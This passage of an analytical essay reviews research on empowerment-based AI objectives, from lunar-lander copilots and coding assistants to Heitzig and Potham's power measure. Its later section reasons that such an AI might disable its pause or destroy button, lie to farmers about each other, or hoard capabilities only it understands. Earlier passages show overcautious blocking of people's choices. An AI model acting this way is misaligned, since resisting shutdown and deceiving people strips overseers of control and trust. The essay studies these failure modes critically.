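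Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control of the craft higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Their comments suggest that this copilot steadied the craft but reduced their sideways control. It seems to have helped them land partly by taking over some of the flying, so the experiment is better evidence that the bonus helps people succeed at a task than that it gives them more freedom.

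Variance also tracks freedom less closely than empowerment does. Someone sliding down an icy slope might end up in many places without choosing any of them. Two exits at opposite ends of a building have a higher variance in location than ten doors along one short corridor, although the exits offer 1 bit of empowerment and the doors offer 3.3. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes noise is low and about the same everywhere.

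When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, even though the goal of the game was to land. It hovered because a craft in the air can still go to many places. A better estimate of empowerment over the same short period would not fix this, because landing really does reduce what the player can do next.

### Learning effective empowerment from behaviour

To handle more complicated settings, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces empowerment with effective empowerment. This is the same mutual information, but calculated from how a person actually behaves instead of maximized over possible behavior. In the example with two doors to one room, the woman's empowerment is 1.58 bits. Her effective empowerment is 1.5 bits if she uses the four doors equally often and zero if she always uses the same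 door.

The measure is how much information a person's current action gives about the state at a random later time. A discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead that time is on average, which is ten steps when γ is 0.9. The assistant's objective adds up these amounts of information over time, giving later ones less weight, so the assistant also has a reason to help the person reach states where their actions will have more influence.

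The assistant estimates effective empowerment by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. One part of the network is given the situation and the person's action, and learns to recognise which later state followed. Another part does the same without the action. If knowing the action makes the true future much easier to pick out, the action must have influenced it. For example, suppose that seeing the woman take the left-hand door raises the probability that she will be in the kitchen from 25% to 100%. The base-2 logarithm of this fourfold increase is 2 bits, and the assistant's reward is an estimate of that logarithm.

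Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. They assume that people pursue their goals imperfectly but sensibly, that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, and that every state is reachable. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment then guarantees a minimum for the reward people achieve on average, and quadrupling effective empowerment doubles that minimum. This is some justification for using empowerment when goals are unknown. But the guarantee covers only the average over all possible goals, so it may not hold for a particular person's goals.

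They tested the method on harder versions of Du and colleagues' grid, and on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Software trained to imitate human play took the role of the human cook. With two blocks in the grid, both empowerment methods eventually did about equally well, although the new one learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In Overcooked's cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for random movement, 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the cook's rewards, and 5.1 for the older method. It also did best in the other two kitchens, but by smaller margins.

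The method relies on seeing the person's actions, which may be hard outside a game. An assistant that can limit its own observations might also exploit the measure. The experiments included no real people, so they can't show whether anyone would feel helped or freer.

Effective empowerment is easier to estimate than the maximum, and it directs help towards things people actually do, but it is a worse measure of freedom. A man who takes the same road to work every day has no effective empowerment over his route, whether or not the other roads are open. The measure therefore cannot distinguish habit from a lack of alternatives, a difference that matters to theorists of negative liberty. An assistant able to influence people might also score better by making them less predictable, as long as their varied actions had different consequences.

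### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

AI assistants often give programmers a long block of code that starts well but then implements something they didn't want. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to stop earlier. Their method, Empower, teaches a large language model to write only what the programmer would predictably have written anyway and leave the rest to them.

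To create a training example, the method cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each token that came next. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write it and then stop. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying them in order gives total probabilities of 0.9, 0.81, 0.41, 0.12 and 0.02. The assistant learns to write two tokens with a threshold of 0.8, roughly what the researchers used in their simulations, and four with the threshold of about 0.06 from their user study.

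This relates to empowerment because an action that is certain in advance carries no information. The mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. If the token is nearly certain, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the later text, so the programmer loses little if the assistant types it instead.

An unpredictable token may still matter very little, as when a programmer chooses a name for a variable. Empower measures predictability, so it gives only a rough upper limit on effective empowerment. Effective empowerment itself ignores options that people never use. Empower copies selected passages from finished programs rather than searching for ways to raise a score, so it exerts much less optimisation pressure than the methods above and has fewer ways to exploit its measure.

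The training text came from 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution attempted by another language model, Gemma. In the main simulation, Gemma also played the programmer, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding up to ten tokens of its own at a time. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with untrained assistants, some limited to short suggestions, and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The simulated programmer solved more of the 554 competition problems with Empower than with any of the other assistants. Across the assistant models, the programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with one of the trained alternatives.

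The user study is more informative because it involved 18 real people. Each worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from the participant and the researcher. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
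|---|---|---|
| Participants who would more enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of 18 participants. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. So the preference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Participants also judged Empower's suggestions more relevant by 61% to 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

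People evidently preferred an assistant that interrupted them less and left them less to clean up. The 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* interprets this as a preference for assistants that do the easy parts and leave people the interesting work. That may be right, but the results mostly measure approval and don't show that participants could achieve more with Empower. The rival assistant's suggestions were also almost twice as long, so people might also have liked an assistant that simply wrote shorter suggestions.

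Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take predictable actions automatically in other settings. This is convenient for closing brackets in a program but riskier elsewhere, because people can be predictable about things that matter. The woman whose family never let her study would predictably ignore an advertisement for an evening class. An assistant trained this way might delete the advertisement for her, and its measure would record almost no loss.

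### Cannell's case for empowerment

Jacob Cannell makes a much larger claim than these researchers. He claims that a powerful AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values if it maximised people's empowerment. Steven Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) describes him as a blogger on neuroscience and AI safety who was also running a startup.

Cannell's argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require many of the same means. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to compose an opera both do better if they stay alive, learn more and have more resources. Cannell thinks that the further ahead people plan, the more their best plans resemble each other. In the limit, a plan that maximises a person's power would also maximise whatever that person values. He expresses this as a formula in which a measure of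 power replaces the unknown values as the discount factor approaches 1. The formula is a sketch, not a proof, and he accepts that it holds only for some sets of values.

If Cannell is right, empowerment has a great advantage over smiles or ratings. Designers who try to specify human values will make mistakes, and those mistakes become more serious as an AI plans further ahead and as people's values change. Empowerment should become a better proxy over longer periods, because different goals then call for the same means. He therefore considers it the proxy least vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

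He also thinks empowerment explains much of what people already want. Evolution would have favoured animals that kept their options open. Curiosity, the desire for status and even fun could be ways of doing this. He regards sex and reproduction as the main exception.

He cites experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues as evidence that an AI can serve someone else's empowerment. In them, a software assistant increased the number of states another agent could reach. It opened a door for the other agent, then stood aside to let it enter a tunnel with a large reward at the end. When the assistant planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside a tunnel can reach fewer states. Planning further ahead fixed this only because the agent could leave the tunnel with its prospects intact or improved. But some of the choices people care about most, such as having a child, close off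 options for decades.

Cannell admits that an AI built to empower people would at first behave much like one built to empower itself, because an AI needs power before it can give any away. People would have trouble telling the two systems apart by what the systems said or did. He suggests testing such systems in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings.

### Enjoyment and suffering

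People accumulate money, health and skill partly to use them, and Cannell's critics argue that an AI maximising empowerment would favour leaving these unused. Commenters on his post mention a tourist who boards a deep-sea submarine and a protester who chains herself to a tree, both of whom give up options on purpose.

Tomas's walk in the mountains shows how badly the arithmetic can go. Suppose he could reliably bring about any of 1,024 distinct futures next year, which gives him 10 bits of empowerment. Removing one of them, the walk, costs him about 0.0014 bits. A 2% risk of dying on the walk costs about 0.2 bits, because a dead man has no empowerment. An assistant maximising his empowerment would block the trip, since the risk counts more than a hundred times as much as the lost option. How much he wants to go doesn't enter the calculation. (The numbers are invented, but any single option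 is worth very little to someone who has a thousand.)

Cannell accepts that empowerment always favours the long term, and says this is why his title includes "almost". He would use learned human values for the short term, which he expects to be easier to model. He also thinks much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. The submarine trip costs money but gives the tourist a story that may impress her friends. An expensive meal eaten alone is a clearer case of pure enjoyment.

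This concession is bigger than "almost" suggests, because meals, conversations and walks make up much of what is good in a life. An AI that pursued both enjoyment and empowerment would need to weigh one against the other, which is as difficult as weighing Tomas's health against his freedom. Cannell suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's own, but he acknowledges that the closer the match, the less his convergence argument applies.

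One commenter cited the hovering lunar lander as evidence that maximising empowerment is unsafe. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that landing would be the empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live on the moon for years afterwards. He is probably right about that version, but the commenter also had a sound response, which was that too short a horizon makes an AI hover and too long a one makes it hoard, so someone has to choose the horizon carefully.

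Suffering raises a separate problem, because empowerment doesn't measure how anything feels. If two women can bring about exactly the same futures but one is in constant pain, they have equal empowerment. An AI maximizing empowerment would have a reason to treat the pain only if it limited what she could do. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. Cannell answers that these desires evolved to serve empowerment, so such an AI would probably keep fun in some form. But a desire can evolve because it serves one purpose and still be a desire for something else. People like eating fruit partly because their ancestors needed the nutrients, but few would accept getting those nutrients through a drip instead.

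The commenter JenniferRM asked what such an AI would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, she wanted to die. Cannell agreed that an AI maximising only her empowerment would not support this. He argued that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because such wishes come from suffering and most people would rather stop suffering than die. Another commenter pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. Cannell's argument is somewhat persuasive where the suffering is treatable, but JenniferRM's example was about consent. She proposed that the AI suggest ways for people to empower themselves and let them refuse, so that it could pursue its goal only with their agreement.

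### Changed personalities and scrambled control

Charlie Steiner, another critic, compares people's values to rivers and empowerment to the ocean, which many rivers reach and where nobody can tell which river the water came from. He argues that an AI designed to make him powerful would ignore what he wanted power for, and might change him into someone who wanted only power. Steiner, a sadist and a machine obsessed with paperclips would then all end up wanting the same thing.

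Cannell replies that an AI far more capable than people would do better to gather resources for them than to make them greedier. He adds that it would have to preserve their identity, since empowering someone requires that person to still exist. Steiner answers that an AI would treat identity as a constraint and search for the most powerful being that still met it. If its test for "the same person" had flaws, the search would tend to find them, as with Hibbard's smile recogniser.

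Cannell concedes that optimising for empowerment alone might eventually remove some human values, though not most. He adds that competition would push future people in the same direction anyway. Byrnes replies that the values most at risk are those that determine what a powerful civilisation does with its power. Byrnes's point seems stronger, because competitive pressure on human values is no reason to build an AI that adds to it.

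One commenter objects to the mathematics with an example in which an AI puts a person in front of a box, scrambles their actions with a code, and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different future, so the person has enormous empowerment, but they have no idea what any action will do. Effective empowerment has the same flaw, because scrambling preserves all the information in a person's actions.

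Cannell's post describes a related problem. Anyone could type the string of characters that would unlock billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation would treat the money as already theirs. He proposes counting only futures that a person could realistically work out how to reach. This would also deal with the box, but it requires a model of what people know and can plan, and makes the measure very different from the simple formula. Heitzig and Potham instead replace bits with a count of the goals a person could reach.

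### What the trained system would value

Even if maximising empowerment were a good goal, developers would still have to give an AI that goal. Byrnes doubts that a clear enough concept of empowerment would arise by itself. He has the concept, but says he has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. An AI that learned the concept from everyday examples might be equally unable to apply it in unfamiliar situations. He would prefer that people work out the formula first and then teach it to the AI with many examples.

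He also worries that training might produce a different motive from the intended one. A person distressed by someone else's helplessness can relieve that distress by helping, by avoiding thinking about the helpless person, or by deciding that this person doesn't count. Training that merely made others' helplessness unpleasant for an AI could reinforce any of these responses.

Cannell replies that he means empowerment to be the AI's built-in objective, computed from its model of the world, and not a concept it learns. He agrees that connecting an objective to the right part of a learned model is a fundamental problem, but says that designers of any advanced AI will have to solve it. If he is right, empowerment doesn't make this part of alignment easier. The AI would still need a reliable way to find people in its model and to tell which future beings are the same people.

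### Losses to bystanders

An assistant can also empower one person by taking control away from someone else. For instance, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms and leave none of them for the rest of the team. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this bystander disempowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

They measure the bystander's loss of empowerment by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant that acts at random. For each assistant, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, giving later moments less weight. If the total is 12 bits with the reference and 9 bits with the trained assistant, the loss is 3 bits. Any positive loss counts as disempowerment.

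Their theorem gives a condition for such a loss. Some actions increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense, and the trained assistant may choose them more often than the reference does. If that difference in frequency, multiplied by the smallest loss that one of these actions causes, exceeds everything the bystander could gain from the assistant's other behaviour, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often assistants will choose such actions.

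Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant either maximised the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, or inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers tested four sets of assistant abilities, with 100 layouts for each.

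| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: maximising user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The often-quoted range of 27% to 96% therefore combines results from two different objectives. Assistants that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, while the 96% figure comes from goal inference. The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two more capable assistants.

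Yang and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap in the last row. An assistant focused on one goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it gains less by stopping them. If so, part of the better result comes from a modelling assumption rather than regard for the bystander.

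The empowerment objective caused its own kinds of harm. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

The results also depend on what the assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as a loss for the bystander when the comparison is an assistant that moves boxes at random, since that assistant could free the bystander by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing. The choice of comparison therefore settles, by assumption, whether failing to free someone counts as taking away their freedom.

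The simulated people also never adapt. Both follow fixed route-finding programs, so a bystander whose way is blocked keeps trying to get through. A real colleague might complain, move the box back, get an assistant of her own, or give up and work somewhere else. These responses could reduce the harm or make it worse, and a five-by-five grid can't show which is more likely.

In a preliminary trial, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts in which maximising the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The sum weights the two people equally, which is one possible choice, and the researchers note that no fact settles whose empowerment should count for more. An assistant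 in a real office would need to know what every bystander was able to do, including people who had just walked in.

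## Human power as the ability to reach many goals

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have proposed a measure of human power that depends on how many goals a person could reach, and how reliably. A woman facing 1,024 unlabelled buttons, each leading to a different future, can get what she wants only by luck, like the person at the scrambling box. Her empowerment is 10 bits, but Heitzig and Potham's measure would give her −10 bits.

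In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) built an objective for AI systems from this measure. They revised the theory in August 2026. Their AI would try to keep everyone able to reach a wide range of goals, without trying to find out what anyone wants. They want to know whether this is enough to make a system useful as well as safe.

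### One person's power

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the woman lives in Lisbon. For each possible goal g, the AI estimates C(g), her chance of reaching it if she tried, discounted for delay. If the discount is 1% per step, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. The estimate relies on a model of how she would behave, including her mistakes, and on predictions of what other people and the AI itself will do.

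Her power in bits is then

W = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all her possible goals and ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham favour a ζ of 2. Ignoring delays, this gives:

| Situation | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can bring about either of two goals for certain | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1 bit |
| She has a 50% chance of reaching any of four goals | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 0 bits |
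| One outcome is certain, whatever she does | 1² = 1 | 0 bits |
| 1,024 unlabelled buttons | 1,024 × (1/1,024)² = 1/1,024 | −10 bits |

With a ζ of 1, the first two situations would both score 1 bit.

This measure improves on effective empowerment because it includes goals that people never pursue. The woman whose family never let her study would have little chance of getting a degree even if she wanted one, so her score is low however contented she is. If a man always takes the same road to work, the other roads still add to his score as long as they are open.

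The last two rows show that a person's score can rise without her gaining any control, which is a less attractive feature of the measure. Suppose a care home's staff put a resident in one of four armchairs at random each morning. She has −2 bits of power over the choice of chair. If they start using the same chair every day, her score rises to 0. Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 partly because it gives equal and opposite scores to full control over k outcomes (log₂ k bits) and leaving them all to chance (−log₂ k bits).

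### Other people, later times and risk

Earlier work on empowerment assumed an assistant with a single user, as Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. Heitzig and Potham include everyone the AI affects:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW).

The sum covers all these people, and ξ (xi) determines how much inequality matters. If ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each (one either-or choice), each contributes a half, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1. The other's contribution shrinks as their power grows but never reaches 0, so P stays below 0 however much power they gain.

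With a ξ of 1, the formula protects a person's last choice against gains to only one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum drops to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k people who start at 1 bit can never make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33, and P would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

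Larger groups with more power raise the same problem. If everyone starts with 10 bits and ξ is 1, the AI could take away all of one person's choices to double the choices of 2,047 others. Heitzig and Potham expect some readers to find their aversion to inequality extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But with a ξ of 1, it may be too weak to secure those rights.

The objective doesn't guarantee an equal split of resources either. If each person's power rises in proportion to their money, the AI divides the money equally. But if m units of a resource give a person m² bits of power, and there is one unit to divide between two people, the AI gives it all to one of them.

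The AI also has to combine different times and possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ].

Here E is the average over possible futures, the sum runs over the present and later times t, and γ makes later times count for less. A larger η (eta) favours keeping power steady over time, and a larger ρ (rho) favours avoiding risk. With η and ρ at 1 and no discounting, two periods at 2 bits are better than one at 1 bit and one at 3. A coin toss between 0 and 4 bits is worth only about 0.9 bits.

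This aversion to risk would make an assistant very protective. Suppose Tomas can reliably reach 1,024 goals, one of which is his mountain walk, and his score is 0 bits if he dies. Measured at a single later moment, his score falls from 10 bits to about 5.6 with a 2% risk of death. The same risk lowered his ordinary empowerment by only 0.2 bits. The assistant would allow the walk only if it estimated the risk at below about one in a million. In a similar example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the AI would give a person with 100 other options a pill that causes a permanent coma only if her chance of taking it at each step were below about one in a million.

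### What follows from the axioms

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. Under the independence axiom, a goal that is equally reachable in two situations does not affect which situation gives more power. Together with axioms that make the order of goals irrelevant and every increase in C count, this means that power must depend on a sum over goals.

Another axiom requires that delaying everything equally not change which situation ranks higher. This requirement leads to the exponent ζ, and a preference for reliable goals makes ζ greater than 1. The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up across unrelated parts of life. For example, a person who can choose any of four lunches and any of eight films has 2 + 3 = 5 bits of power, because there are 32 combinations.

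| Step | What the axioms settle | What the designers still choose |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | C rises with the chance of reaching the goal | The discounted chance itself, as the simplest formula |
| One person | The logarithm of a sum of C^ζ, with ζ above 1 | The value of ζ and the list of goals |
| Several people | The formula for P, with ξ above 0 | The value of ξ |
| Time | One of three formulas | The formula that favours steady power, η and the discount |
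| Risk | One of three formulas | The formula that favours certainty, and ρ |

The proofs show what follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are correct. For instance, one axiom is that adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing, and this assumption partly determines how the AI treats inequality.

### Counting goals and counting options

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem shows that similar axioms lead to ranking sets of options by size. The first axiom is that all sets with only one option offer the same freedom. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either one alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank.

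Comparing two jobs with two toothpastes shows how the proof works. The single option of nursing offers the same freedom as the single option of mint toothpaste. Adding teaching to both sets keeps them equal, so nursing and teaching offer the same freedom as mint and teaching. Teaching alone also offers the same freedom as aniseed toothpaste alone, so adding mint to both makes mint and teaching equal to mint and aniseed. The two jobs therefore offer the same freedom as the two toothpastes, and by the second and third axioms three toothpastes offer more than the two jobs.

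Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms for one person, too, what the goals are doesn't matter, every addition counts, and a version of independence holds. If every goal is certain, W gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's count, and so does ordinary empowerment. The newer measure adds a way to handle uncertainty, mistakes and groups of people.

Independence causes much of the trouble with toothpaste because it doesn't let an addition count for more when it makes the choice more varied. Most people would say that adding a career to a choice of toothpastes adds more than a second toothpaste does, because a career is a different kind of option. The first axiom also treats having only one terrible option as no less free than having only one excellent option. That may be right for freedom alone, but someone who cares about freedom worth having needs to know what the option is.

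One remedy is to give some goals more weight than others. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could start with equal weights and adjust them as it learned what people wanted. Choosing a career would then probably count for more than choosing a toothpaste. But if the woman whose family never let her study had stopped wanting a degree, the AI would learn to give that goal little weight, and her score would no longer reflect that she had been denied an education.

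### Soft maximisation

Under soft maximisation, Heitzig and Potham's AI takes each action with probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the action's long-term score in bits and βᵣ sets how strongly a higher score raises that probability. When βᵣ is 0, all actions are equally likely. When βᵣ is 5 and the AI has two actions whose scores differ by one bit, the higher-scoring action is 32 times as likely as the other, so the AI takes it about 97% of the time.

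They expect their measure to miss some subtle aspects of power and worry that full maximisation would push those aspects to extremes, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Soft maximisation helps with small errors. But if the measure overrates a harmful action by 10 bits and βᵣ is 5, the AI is 2^50 times as likely to take that action as a harmless one.

Soft maximisation also makes the AI occasionally do things it rates badly. If the AI is in a room with a switch that would destroy the world, it has some chance of flipping it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could plan as if it would make many mistakes later, which would give it a reason to stay out of the room, but use a higher βᵣ when it acts.

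Designers could also use the measure as a floor. The AI would then help its user with ordinary requests, but only in ways it didn't expect to reduce people's long-term power. A strict floor might sometimes rule out everything the AI could do.

### Menus, labels and confirmation

An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when there are more options. If one of k options gives someone what she wants, her chance of choosing it is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means she chooses more carefully. Her power is

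W = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)].

The best k is where adding options stops raising W. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), so k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). If β = ζ = 2, k is about 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Chance of choosing the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

Heitzig and Potham say their AI would avoid overwhelming people, but even with six options, this person chooses wrongly 40% of the time. A more careful chooser with a β of 5 would get 147 options and choose wrongly about half the time. Raising ζ to 10 would cut her menu to about 16 options and her error rate to about 9%. The axioms require only that ζ be above 1, so they don't determine which menu is better.

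The AI also has a reason to label the buttons it offers people. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the AI can do task A, do task B, or let a person choose between them with two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. If the AI does task A, her power is 0 bits because one outcome is certain. If the AI commits to what each button does and she presses the right one with probability p, the sum is 2p², which is 2 (or 1 bit) if she never makes a mistake.

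However, when p is below about 71%, 2p² is less than 1, and the AI gets a higher score by doing one of the tasks without asking. A resident with dementia who pressed the right button two times out of three would lose the choice, unless the AI found a way to make her more reliable.

Asking for confirmation is one way to do this. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time. If the AI requires two matching commands, she gives the right one twice 81% of the time and the wrong one twice 1% of the time. The commands differ the other 18% of the time, and she starts again. She ends up with the wrong result only about 1.2% of the time, but each extra command takes a step. Discounted by 1% per step, her chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 with one command, 0.964 with two matching commands and 0.958 with three.

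An AI that considers only her present power would therefore ask for two commands. In the 2025 version of this calculation, the best number was three, because that version didn't discount the time taken by the successful attempt. An AI maximising ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because its calculation ignores human mistakes.

### Resistance to shutdown, deception and the AI's own power

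Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. Suppose an AI has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. A working button gives people another choice, but if they destroy the AI, they lose its help for good. The AI would therefore usually disable the destroy button. It would leave the pause button working unless it expected people to use either button often or thought its own help was very valuable.

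The way designers count goals affects how valuable an AI's help must be before the AI has a reason to disable its pause button. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 example, a person has 100 options with the AI's help, the pause button adds one more, and the AI expects her to pause it 1% of the time. They conclude that the AI would disable both buttons only if she had about one option without its help. But reworking the comparison between a working pause button and none gives a threshold of about 49 options, so an AI that roughly doubled her options would have a reason to disable the button.

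In the 2026 version, the button doubles the number of goals, because each existing goal can be combined with either a paused or a running AI. The proof seems to treat bits as numbers of options. If we use bits throughout and keep the other settings from the 2025 example, the AI disables the pause button when its help multiplies her options by more than about 100. With either way of counting, the more useful an AI believes it is, the more reason it has to resist a pause.

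The AI might also deceive people about each other. In an example adapted from the 2025 paper, two farmers share a well, and each can pump freely or hold back. If both pump freely, each has a one in six chance of a good harvest. If only one does, that farmer is certain of a good harvest and the other has a one in three chance. If both hold back, each has a three in four chance.

When the farmers correctly predict each other's behaviour, one pumps freely and the other holds back. With ζ and ξ at their usual values of 2 and 1, P is then about −3.3 bits. If the AI convinces each farmer that the other will pump freely, both hold back and P rises to about −1.8 bits. The farmers' chances become more equal and higher on average, but one farmer loses a guaranteed harvest because the AI lied.

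An AI could also gain more power than it gives people. Heitzig and Potham imagine one that opens a series of boxes full of switches. It gives people the switches whose labels they can read. It keeps the rest, a larger number with labels only it can read, because handing them over would waste time. It would use its own switches if it needed them to open the next box. An AI doing research might likewise make many discoveries that only it could understand.

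Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects happen only when they increase human power as the AI measures it, so it isn't clear that they are bad. This is reasonable if the measure and the AI's predictions are right. But people want a pause button largely in case the measure or the predictions are wrong, and the AI may then also misjudge the button's usefulness.

The proposed adjustments address some of these problems. Designers could make the AI assume a small risk that it will break down or that it will start trying to minimise human power. The first assumption would discourage it from making people dependent on it, and the second might also give it a reason to keep an off switch. To discourage lying, designers could penalise differences between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. They would still have to choose the size of the penalty, since a small one might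 not stop the AI from lying to the farmers.

### The locked-door experiment

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper includes one learning experiment, in a small grid. A simulated person wants to reach a square behind a locked door that only a robot can open. The robot isn't given this goal and treats every open square as a possible goal.

The software first learned how the person would walk towards each possible goal. The robot then learned by trial and error, with a reward that depended on the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

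This shows that software can calculate the measure in a simple case and learn useful behaviour from it. But an AI trained to increase ordinary empowerment would also have reason to open the door, so the result is little evidence that the new measure works better. The experiment included only one person, so it doesn't test how the AI divides power between people, and it had no pause button. The 2026 paper reports no further learning experiments and leaves testing to a companion paper.

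### What the AI's model decides

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper lists "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the AI's expected behaviours. Whether this protects anyone depends on the AI's world model, which supplies the possible goals, the predictions of human behaviour and the list of people who count.

Heitzig and Potham avoid defining well-being. They say that being able to pursue diverse goals is essential for it, and measure that ability instead. Unlike ordinary empowerment, their measure can count relief from pain directly, as long as the model records pain. But it gives relief the same weight as any other goal, which is also a judgement about what matters. Someone who could reach a thousand other goals would have only a slightly lower score after losing relief from pain.

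As with ordinary empowerment, the model's level of detail matters. If it lists 20 television channels but only one kind of walk for a care home resident, replacing the walk with two more channels would raise the number of options from 21 to 22. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can divide some activities more finely than others. They consider treating each possible state of the world as a goal, but the score would then depend on how finely the model divides the world.

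Goals can also overlap. If a resident's possible goals include a warm room, clean sheets and lunch at noon, and the home always provides all three, these goals alone give her a power score of about 1.6 bits, even though she can't choose anything. The 2025 paper suggests using mutually exclusive goals, which avoids this problem. The 2026 version requires only that every state satisfy at least one goal, so goals can still overlap.

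The model of human behaviour isn't purely descriptive either. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes people expect the worst from it unless it has committed to do better. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. The assumption may have that effect, but it could also make the AI underestimate how well people manage when it has promised nothing. They also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which would let the AI overestimate how much power people have.

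Like ordinary empowerment, the measure does not account for arbitrary power, since a person can score highly merely because the AI predicts that it will go along with her wishes. Binding commitments would partly address this republican objection, because the AI would give up some of its ability to interfere. But she would still depend on the AI to decide which commitments to make.

The formula for P needs a fixed list of people, because every person with finite power adds to the sum and so lowers P. If two people have 1 bit each, P is 0. When one of them dies, P rises to 1 if the AI stops counting that person, but falls to about −0.6 if it keeps counting them at 0 bits. Adding a newborn to the list would also lower P, however well the child's life went. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human, but don't propose a solution.

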